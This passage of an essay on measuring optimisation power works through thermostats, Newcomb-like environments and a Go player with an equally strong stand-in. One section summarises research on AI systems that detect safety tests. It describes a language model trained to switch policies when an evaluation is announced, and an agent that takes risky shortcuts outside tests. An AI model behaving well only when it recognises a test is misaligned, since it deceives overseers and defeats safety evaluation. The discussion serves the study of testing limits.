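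### Capacity and effect

Defenders of the data-processing argument can reply that robustness is a capacity, while the theorem concerns effects. If it was 5°C outside all winter, the thermostat made the room no warmer than the timer would have. The thermostat could have coped with a frost, but that ability had no effect because there was no frost.

The reply is right about the theorem, but its conclusion depends on what we count as the environment. Someone choosing a heating control in autumn doesn't know what the winter will be like, and can include that uncertainty in the environment. If each day is equally likely to be 5°C or −5°C, the thermostat keeps the room at 20°C every day, and the timer does so only on the 5°C days. The divergence over room temperature is then log₂(1/0.5), or 1 bit. If only one day in 1,000 is at −5°C, the divergence is 0.0014 bits, and if such a day is impossible,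 it is zero. The thermostat's capacity to handle colder days therefore affects the divergence whenever those days have some chance of occurring.

Control theory gives a limit on what the sensor can add. *Information-theoretic approach to the study of control systems* compares closed-loop controllers, which respond to the state of a system, with open-loop controllers, which don't. It measures how much each kind can reduce the entropy of the state, and proves that one bit of information from the sensor improves on open-loop control by at most one bit. *Open Problems on Information and Feedback Controlled Systems* (2012) gives the inequality as

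ΔH(closed) ≤ ΔH(open) + I(X; C),

where X is the state of the system and C is the controller.

With both kinds of day equally likely, the weather has an entropy of 1 bit. The timer leaves the room at either 20°C or 10°C, so the room's temperature also has an entropy of 1 bit. Changing the timer's fixed running time would not reduce this entropy, because it would move both temperatures by the same amount. The thermostat leaves the room at 20°C whatever the weather, so it removes the whole bit, and it needs one bit of information to do so. When the weather never varies, the mutual information is zero and a sensor adds nothing. *Information-theoretic formulation of dynamical systems* (2021) defines control as open-loop when the actuator and the state share no information. By that definition, a thermostat in constant weather is an open-loop controller, like the timer.

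I(X; C) therefore depends on the weather as well as on the thermostat. Measuring the thermostat alone requires choosing a range of conditions to test it in, and the score will depend on that choice. Flint doesn't try to score the thermostat alone. He thinks asking which part of an optimising system does the optimising is like asking whether the planet or the star does the orbiting. Kenton and colleagues object that this leaves open which part is the agent and which is its environment. The data-processing argument needs that division, since it compares two policies in the same environment.

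### Changing the conditions on purpose

An investigator can try to tell the devices apart by cooling the air outside and watching the heater. That rules out the timer, but not a third device that reads an outdoor thermometer and runs the heater for one minute an hour for every degree below 20°C. At −5°C, this device and the thermostat both run the heater for 25 minutes an hour. Cooling the outside air to −15°C doesn't help, because both then run it for 35 minutes. The investigator needs a different kind of change, such as an oven in the room that supplies as much heat as five minutes of the heater. With the outside air at 5°C, the thermostat cuts the heating to 10 minutes, while the other device continues with 15 and the room warms to 25°C.

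Khanbayov, Sohail and colleagues (2026), in *One Perturbation Is Not Enough*, prove a general version for systems whose answer is a product of powers of their inputs. Testing whether such a system uses all n of its inputs takes at least n independent changes, and making one change larger never replaces a missing one. Their example is a model that estimates a droplet's speed from a video with a ruler in the frame. If the ruler's marks are relabelled to stand for twice the distance, the estimate should double. If it stays the same, the model may be ignoring only the ruler or the whole video. In their tests, they could not distinguish any of three models from the same model instructed to ignore the video.

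More tests help only if they reach the histories where two systems differ. Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment*, applies this to safety tests of AI systems that may be able to recognise a test. The result, which he calls normative indistinguishability, has three assumptions:

- The evaluator sees behaviour only on a finite set of histories.
- The possible policies include some that respond to a signal z, which is anything the system can observe that is correlated with being tested.
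- Two of the possible systems have policies that agree on all the tested histories but differ on others.

The theorem concludes that no test limited to those histories can tell the two systems apart. The proof multiplies probabilities along a history, as in the garden example, and averages over the signal:

P(history) = Σ P(z | test) × P(o₁) π(a₁ | o₁, z) × P(o₂ | o₁, a₁) π(a₂ | o₁, a₁, o₂, z) × …

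where the sum is over the values of z. The two policies agree on every factor that can occur in the test, so each history has the same probability under both, and any score computed from the histories has the same distribution too.

The third assumption already contains most of the conclusion. The thermostat and the timer satisfy it at 5°C, although neither can recognise a test. The second assumption matters for what a tester should do next, because a system that recognises tests can keep passing new ones as long as they carry the same signal. To show that such systems can exist, Santos-Grueiro trained a small language model to switch policies depending on whether its instructions announced an evaluation. He doesn't claim that testing is useless or that a system that passes is deceptive.

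He also simulated agents crossing a grid with deadly lava. In the tests, guardrails always surround the bridge, but in later use they are present only half the time. One agent avoids the lava regardless, and another takes a risky shortcut when it sees few guardrails. These were their failure rates over 100,000 runs in each condition:

| Agent | In tests | In later use |
|---|---|---|
| Always avoids lava | 0.009% | 0.024% |
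| Takes the shortcut without guardrails | 0.008% | 48.381% |

Here the data-processing inequality can limit the difference between the two conditions. The agent learns which condition it is in only from what it observes, so its behaviour can't differ between them by more than its observations do. Santos-Grueiro states this as a bound on total variation distance,

TV ≤ √(2 I(z; condition)),

with the mutual information in nats and both conditions equally likely. For the guardrails, the mutual information is 0.216 nats and the bound is 0.66. We can do better by using total variation distance throughout. The presence of guardrails has probability 1 in tests and 0.5 in later use, so the distance is 0.5. If the layouts are otherwise alike, the failure rate can rise by at most 50 percentage points. The second agent's rose by about 48.

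If the agent's observations had the same distribution in tests and in use, the bound would be zero, so its behaviour would also have the same distribution in both. Testers therefore gain more from making tests look like ordinary use than from running more of the same tests.

### When the environment reads the policy

So far, both devices have faced the same weather. Now suppose an insurer inspects heating controls before the winter. It charges £100 to insure the pipes in a house with a thermostat and £200 in a house with a timer, because only the thermostat would run the heater for longer in a frost. The winter turns out mild, with the air at 5°C throughout. The heaters run at the same times, but the household with the timer has paid £100 more.

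The proof fails because the insurer responds to the policy rather than to the actions. In the product formula, each observation has probability μ(o | h, a), which is the same for every policy. With the insurer, this becomes μ(o | h, a, π), so the environment's factors may differ between the two systems even when their actions are the same. If we leave the premium out of the trajectory and treat it as an outcome, the trajectories match but the outcome rule differs.

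The best-known example of such an environment is Newcomb's problem. A player can take an opaque box alone, or take it together with a transparent box containing $1,000. A predictor has already put $1,000,000 in the opaque box if it expected the player to take only that box, and nothing otherwise. *Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments* (Bell, Linsefors and colleagues, 2021) studies a version where the predictor knows the player's policy but not how any random choice will turn out. The predictor fills the opaque box with the same probability that the policy gives to taking that box alone. Someone who always takes one box gets $1,000,000. Someone who tosses a fair coin and happens to take one box finds the money there only half the time, so the same action has expected winnings of $500,000.

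The two players' actions have different distributions, so this isn't yet a counterexample to the data-processing argument. When there is only one decision to make, players whose actions have the same distribution have the same policy, and this predictor treats them alike. Bell and colleagues also note that in most versions of the problem the predictor forecasts the action itself with a fixed accuracy, and the player can't randomise unpredictably. Those versions are ordinary fixed environments, so the theorem applies. For example, if the predictor is right 99% of the time, taking one box is worth $990,000 on average to anyone who does it.

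Agents that take the same actions can get different outcomes if the environment looks at a history that never happens, as the insurer did. Alexander and colleagues prove this with two very simple agents. One always takes action A. The other does too, except after one particular history in which its own first action was B. Since it never starts with B, that history never occurs, and both agents take action A forever. Before the first move, the environment simulates each agent on that history. It gives a reward of 1 to an agent that would take A and 0 to one that wouldn't, so only the first agent gets the reward.

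In another of their examples, a button appears on a quarter of turns. The agent gains a point for pressing it and loses a point for ignoring it. On the other turns, the agent loses a point if it would have pressed a button had there been one, and gains a point if it wouldn't have. An agent that presses every button averages −0.5 points a turn, while one that never presses averages +0.5. Four standard learning algorithms averaged between −0.24 and −0.50. If the sequence of buttons is fixed in advance, an agent that has memorised it could press every real button and be disposed to ignore any other. It would average +1 point a turn while taking the same actions as an agent that presses every button it sees.

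Real environments can respond to policies in less artificial ways. Bell and colleagues describe self-driving cars that other drivers know to be cautious. If a car picks a careful or an aggressive style at random each day, other drivers don't know which to expect and treat it the same either way. This experiment may favour careful driving. But once drivers learn that every car of that type is careful, they may cut in front of it more often, making its journeys longer and removing some of the safety benefit. Bell and colleagues think most real situations are only partly like this, since most of a car's surroundings respond to what it does and not to what it would do.

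The data-processing argument still works in such environments if the two policies also agree on every history that the environment takes into account. For the insurer, the devices would have to behave the same way in frosts as well as on mild days. An environment that inspects a system's code or wiring can respond differently to two systems with the same policy, so their code or wiring must match too.

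## Which baseline: a Go player with an equally strong stand-in

In most of the examples so far, the baseline was a coin toss, an ordinary shake of a box or a timer, none of which has an aim. Matching the baseline means something quite different when it is trying to bring something about.

Filan's short post *Frankfurt-style counterexamples for definitions of optimization* gives an example of this. It criticises definitions on which a system optimises for a goal if the goal is better achieved than it would be if the system were missing or randomly scrambled. Filan had already argued that such definitions include too much. They wrongly count a person's liver as optimising the person's bank balance, because without a liver the person would die and stop earning. The newer example is meant to show that the definitions also leave out real optimisers.

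Someone is playing Go, imagining where various moves would lead and choosing the ones that make a win more likely. The player doesn't know that the Go master Shin Jinseo is standing behind them and will take over if they start playing very badly, die or vanish. Removing the player would therefore raise their side's chance of winning. By the definition, the player isn't optimising to win and may even be optimising to lose, though they are plainly trying to win.

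The example follows a pattern from the philosopher Harry Frankfurt, who argued against the principle that people are responsible for what they did only if they could have done otherwise. Suppose a neuroscientist secretly puts a chip in a woman's brain that will force her to shoot a man if she decides not to. She decides to shoot him and does, so the chip never activates. She couldn't have done otherwise, yet she still seems responsible.

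### A stand-in who matches the player

To test the data-processing argument, we need to change the example in a way Filan doesn't. Suppose we replace the master behind the player with a stand-in whose moves have exactly the same distribution as the player's after every history. The baseline is the game this stand-in would play alone.

The other conditions hold. The moves determine who wins, so a record of the moves leaves out nothing that affects the result, and we can assume that the opponent plays the same way against the player and the stand-in. If the player wins 90% of games, so does the stand-in, and the player's score for optimisation power is zero. The stand-in can take over at any point without changing this, because the next move has the same distribution whoever makes it.

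Other baselines give very different scores. If someone moving at random would win one game in a thousand, the player's divergence over results is

0.9 × log₂(0.9/0.001) + 0.1 × log₂(0.1/0.999) ≈ 8.8 − 0.3 = 8.5 bits.

| Who plays instead | Their chance of winning | Player's divergence over results (bits) | Player's effect on the chance of winning (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Someone who always passes | 0 | Infinite | +90 |
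| Random mover | 0.1% | 8.5 | +89.9 |
| Average club player | 50% | 0.53 | +40 |
| Matched stand-in | 90% | 0 | 0 |
| Master | 99% | 0.21 | −9 |

The player and their moves are the same in every row. Individual scores of this kind also don't sum to the score for the people taken together. Removing either the player or the stand-in alone doesn't change the chance of winning, but replacing both with a random mover lowers it by 89.9 percentage points.

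### Difference made, or a bad baseline

We could accept the zero as a measure of the difference the player makes, regardless of effort or aim. A team captain choosing between the player and the stand-in needs this number, since the team will win equally often with either. Filan's example would then be an objection to definitions of an optimiser, but not to this measure.

On this view, finding out whether the player is trying to win requires looking at how they choose their moves. In a 2021 interview with Filan on the podcast AXRP, Evan Hubinger called optimisation notoriously difficult to define. He defines an optimiser as a system that internally searches through possible options for ones that score well on an objective, so his definition needs no baseline. It could distinguish the player from a stand-in that had somehow memorised the player's move probabilities for every position, because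 only the player would be searching.

We could also object that the stand-in is the wrong baseline. People who ask whether someone is steering a game usually want to know how it would go if that person's moves were made without skill, and the stand-in is just as skilled as the player. An opponent wondering why they lose nine games in ten would learn a great deal from the random mover's record but nothing from the stand-in's, because the stand-in would beat them just as often.

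Each view is right for its own question. Using the captain's answer for the opponent's question would be a mistake, because a score of zero doesn't mean that the player has no influence on who wins.

### Replies to Filan

*The ground of optimization* defines optimization by whether a system still reaches its target after a disturbance. Filan notes that this definition handles the Go example well, though perhaps only if the opponent is weaker.

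One commenter defended the definitions that Filan attacks. If the player's ultimate goal is for their side to win, playing on instead of letting the master play is a failure, and a poor score is fair. But the player may have a different goal, such as winning by themselves or having fun, and may be optimising strongly for that.

This reply also works for the matched stand-in. The chance that the player wins by their own moves is 90% if they play and zero if the stand-in does. The data-processing argument doesn't rule out this difference, because the outcome now depends on who made the moves as well as on what the moves were. Two identical games can differ in whether the player won them, so the rule linking moves to outcomes is no longer the same for the player and the stand-in.

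If we can choose any goal, we can describe anyone as aiming at exactly what they did. *Defining optimization* discusses such "trivial optimization targets" and says that they aren't a serious challenge to its definitions, but that the point needs clarifying. The commenter's solution, credited to the alignment researcher Vanessa Kosoy, is to consider only goals that are simple to describe in some background language. This would allow "winning by myself" but exclude a list of every move in a particular game.

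That still leaves the problem that Filan's player doesn't know about the master. The commenter imagines Alice, who has spent her whole life in a room with one button. People outside have given her exhaustive evidence that pressing it creates nice paintings, but it destroys them. Alice likes paintings, so she presses the button regularly. Judged by its effects, her behaviour looks like an attempt to destroy paintings.

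We can avoid this conclusion by averaging over all the worlds Alice might be in, given her evidence, because in most of them the button creates paintings. But the average requires prior probabilities. If we use our own, anyone with different priors will look silly to us, and if we use Alice's, we first have to find out what hers are. The commenter considers this the core problem.

Averaging helps Filan's player, because very few players have a master ready to replace them, and leaving the board normally means losing. It doesn't help a player who knows about an equally strong stand-in, because that player knows their side will win 90% of the time whether they stay or leave.

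### Finding the agent before removing it

Abram Demski's *Meaning and Agency* (2023) raises a more basic difficulty. It discusses Yudkowsky's example of a friend driving him to the airport through an unfamiliar city. Yudkowsky can't predict the turns, but he can predict that they will arrive. To measure the friend's optimisation power, we might compare the journey with one where the friend turns at random at every junction.

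Demski points out that this baseline differs from what Yudkowsky expects. Yudkowsky believes the friend knows the way, so in journeys sampled from his beliefs, the turns would look random but the car would still reach the airport in good time.

Suppose random turns would get the car there on time once in a thousand journeys, and the friend manages it 99% of the time. The friend's divergence from random turns, measured over arrivals, is then about 9.8 bits. If Yudkowsky also forecasts a 99% chance of arriving on time, the friend's divergence from that forecast is zero. Every system has zero power relative to a good enough forecast of it, because the forecast matches the system.

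A useful baseline for the friend therefore has to leave out the friend's competence while keeping the roads and traffic unchanged. Demski accepts that this is often easy, but suspects that a general procedure would need an "agency detector" to pick out what to forget. If so, we can use a baseline to help check something we already take to be an agent, but not to find agents.

In the Go example, the score depends on what we remove. If we remove only the player, the stand-in remains and the score is zero. If we treat the two as a single agent and remove both, the score is 8.5 bits. The data-processing inequality holds in both cases, so it doesn't determine which baseline to use.

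One commenter found the removal less strange than Demski did, because people often learn something about a friend's competence by imagining what a typical person would have done in the same situation. Demski agreed, but doubted that anyone could turn this comparison into satisfying mathematics without relying on an agent detector.

*Meaning and Agency* proposes a test whose baseline is the observer's honest beliefs. A spectator sees the player as an agent trying to win if, after learning the player's move, the spectator would choose the same move for that side. A weak spectator would copy both the player and the stand-in, so both count as agents to them, though a master would often choose differently. The spectator doesn't have to imagine the game without the player or the stand-in.

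Another commenter objected that children are clearly agents, even though adults do everything more competently. Demski replied that children often surprise adults in pursuit of their own goals, and that we can also judge children from the viewpoint of an observer with less time or information.

The test gives only a yes or no. Demski suggests comparing two agents by checking whose choice the spectator would follow after hearing both, but a reader showed that this doesn't always produce a consistent ranking. In the reader's counterexample, Z beats Y and Y beats X, but Z doesn't beat X because the spectator can tell from X's choice when Z has made a mistake.

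### What happens in the optimiser's place

Even when everyone agrees on who the optimiser is, a baseline must specify what behaviour replaces the optimiser's. tgbrooks, a commenter on Wentworth's theorem, asked what an optimiser's output is when there is no optimiser. tgbrooks argued that if the missing optimiser's actions are uniformly random, the theorem's bound is obvious without any mathematics. Any action the optimiser picks already had some probability p, so the results of that action had a probability of at least p. If the output is constant instead, as in the online game with nobody playing, the bound can be infinite and therefore useless.

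Another reader suggested using an "instinctual" player who isn't optimising, perhaps a simple statistical model of what players tend to type, but didn't know how to construct one in general. A baseline that does nothing is possible in Go, since players may pass, but someone who always passes never wins, so the player's divergence from it is infinite. *Some Problems with Ordinal Optimization Frame* treats the baseline as a fixed reference agent to measure against, which may do nothing but doesn't have to.

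An arbitrary baseline can also give a positive score to something that does nothing. A commenter on *Towards Measures of Optimisation* imagined a ranking of outcomes with "the laws of physics continue unbroken" at the top and very many ways of breaking them underneath. If there are a million ways and the baseline makes every outcome equally likely, a stone scores about 20 bits on Yudkowsky's measure when physics continues as normal. The commenter concluded that every measure needs a distribution over what would otherwise have happened, and that people who try to do without one choose one anyway and pretend it is objective.

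A different commenter worried that learning how an agent works would make its results less optimised, if optimisation depends on someone's probabilities. One reply described a robot that tidies a room. If the room had a 1 in 2,048 chance of being tidy without the robot, a tidy room scores 11 bits. The score is based on a comparison with a world without the robot, so learning how the robot works doesn't change it.

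A later reply in the same discussion suggested replacing talk of imaginary worlds with a controlled experiment, in which we set up the messy room twice, put the robot in only one of the rooms, and compare the results. *Optimisation Measures*, the sequel to the post, lets the default distribution describe either the state before anyone optimises or a world where nobody does. The choice matters if a flatmate would have tidied the room anyway. Both rooms then end up equally tidy, so the comparison shows no effect from the robot, even though the room was messy before the robot started.

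The Go player would get the same result. Without the player, the stand-in would play and win 90% of the time. To get the 8.5 bits, an experimenter would have to replace the stand-in with someone who moves at random.

### Inherited steering

If P and Q are the same distribution, then for any third distribution R,

D(P‖R) = D(Q‖R).

So the player and the stand-in have the same score against every baseline, including 8.5 bits against the random mover. A matched policy does the same steering as its baseline, so if the baseline wins nine games in ten, the matched policy does too. The matched policy is harmless if the baseline is harmless and the argument's other conditions hold.

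Sometimes people want this inheritance. The dam's owners want an imitator that steers the river exactly as the trusted operator does, which requires more power over the river than unattended gates have. A score of zero relative to the operator is reassuring only because the owners already have reasons to trust the operator.

The stand-in may also owe its skill to the player. *Probability Infects Concepts it Touches* asks whether the Bible performs optimisation, since the world would look different without it, or whether the credit belongs to its authors. A similar question arises if the stand-in learned Go entirely by copying the player. If the player leaves today, their side still wins 90% of games, so the player scores zero bits. If the player had left before the stand-in learned anything, their side might have had nobody better than a random mover, and the player would score 8.5 bits.

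If a club replaces its player every season with someone who exactly matches the previous one, the fiftieth replacement still matches the original player, but small differences can build up. Suppose the original player moves at random and each replacement multiplies the odds of winning by 1.2. The results never diverge by more than about 0.006 bits from one season to the next, but the fiftieth replacement wins about 90% of games and diverges from the original player by 8.5 bits. An investigator who used last season's player as the baseline would need at least 3,300 games to meet the one-in-a-million standard, while one who used the original player would need about three games to detect the fiftieth replacement.
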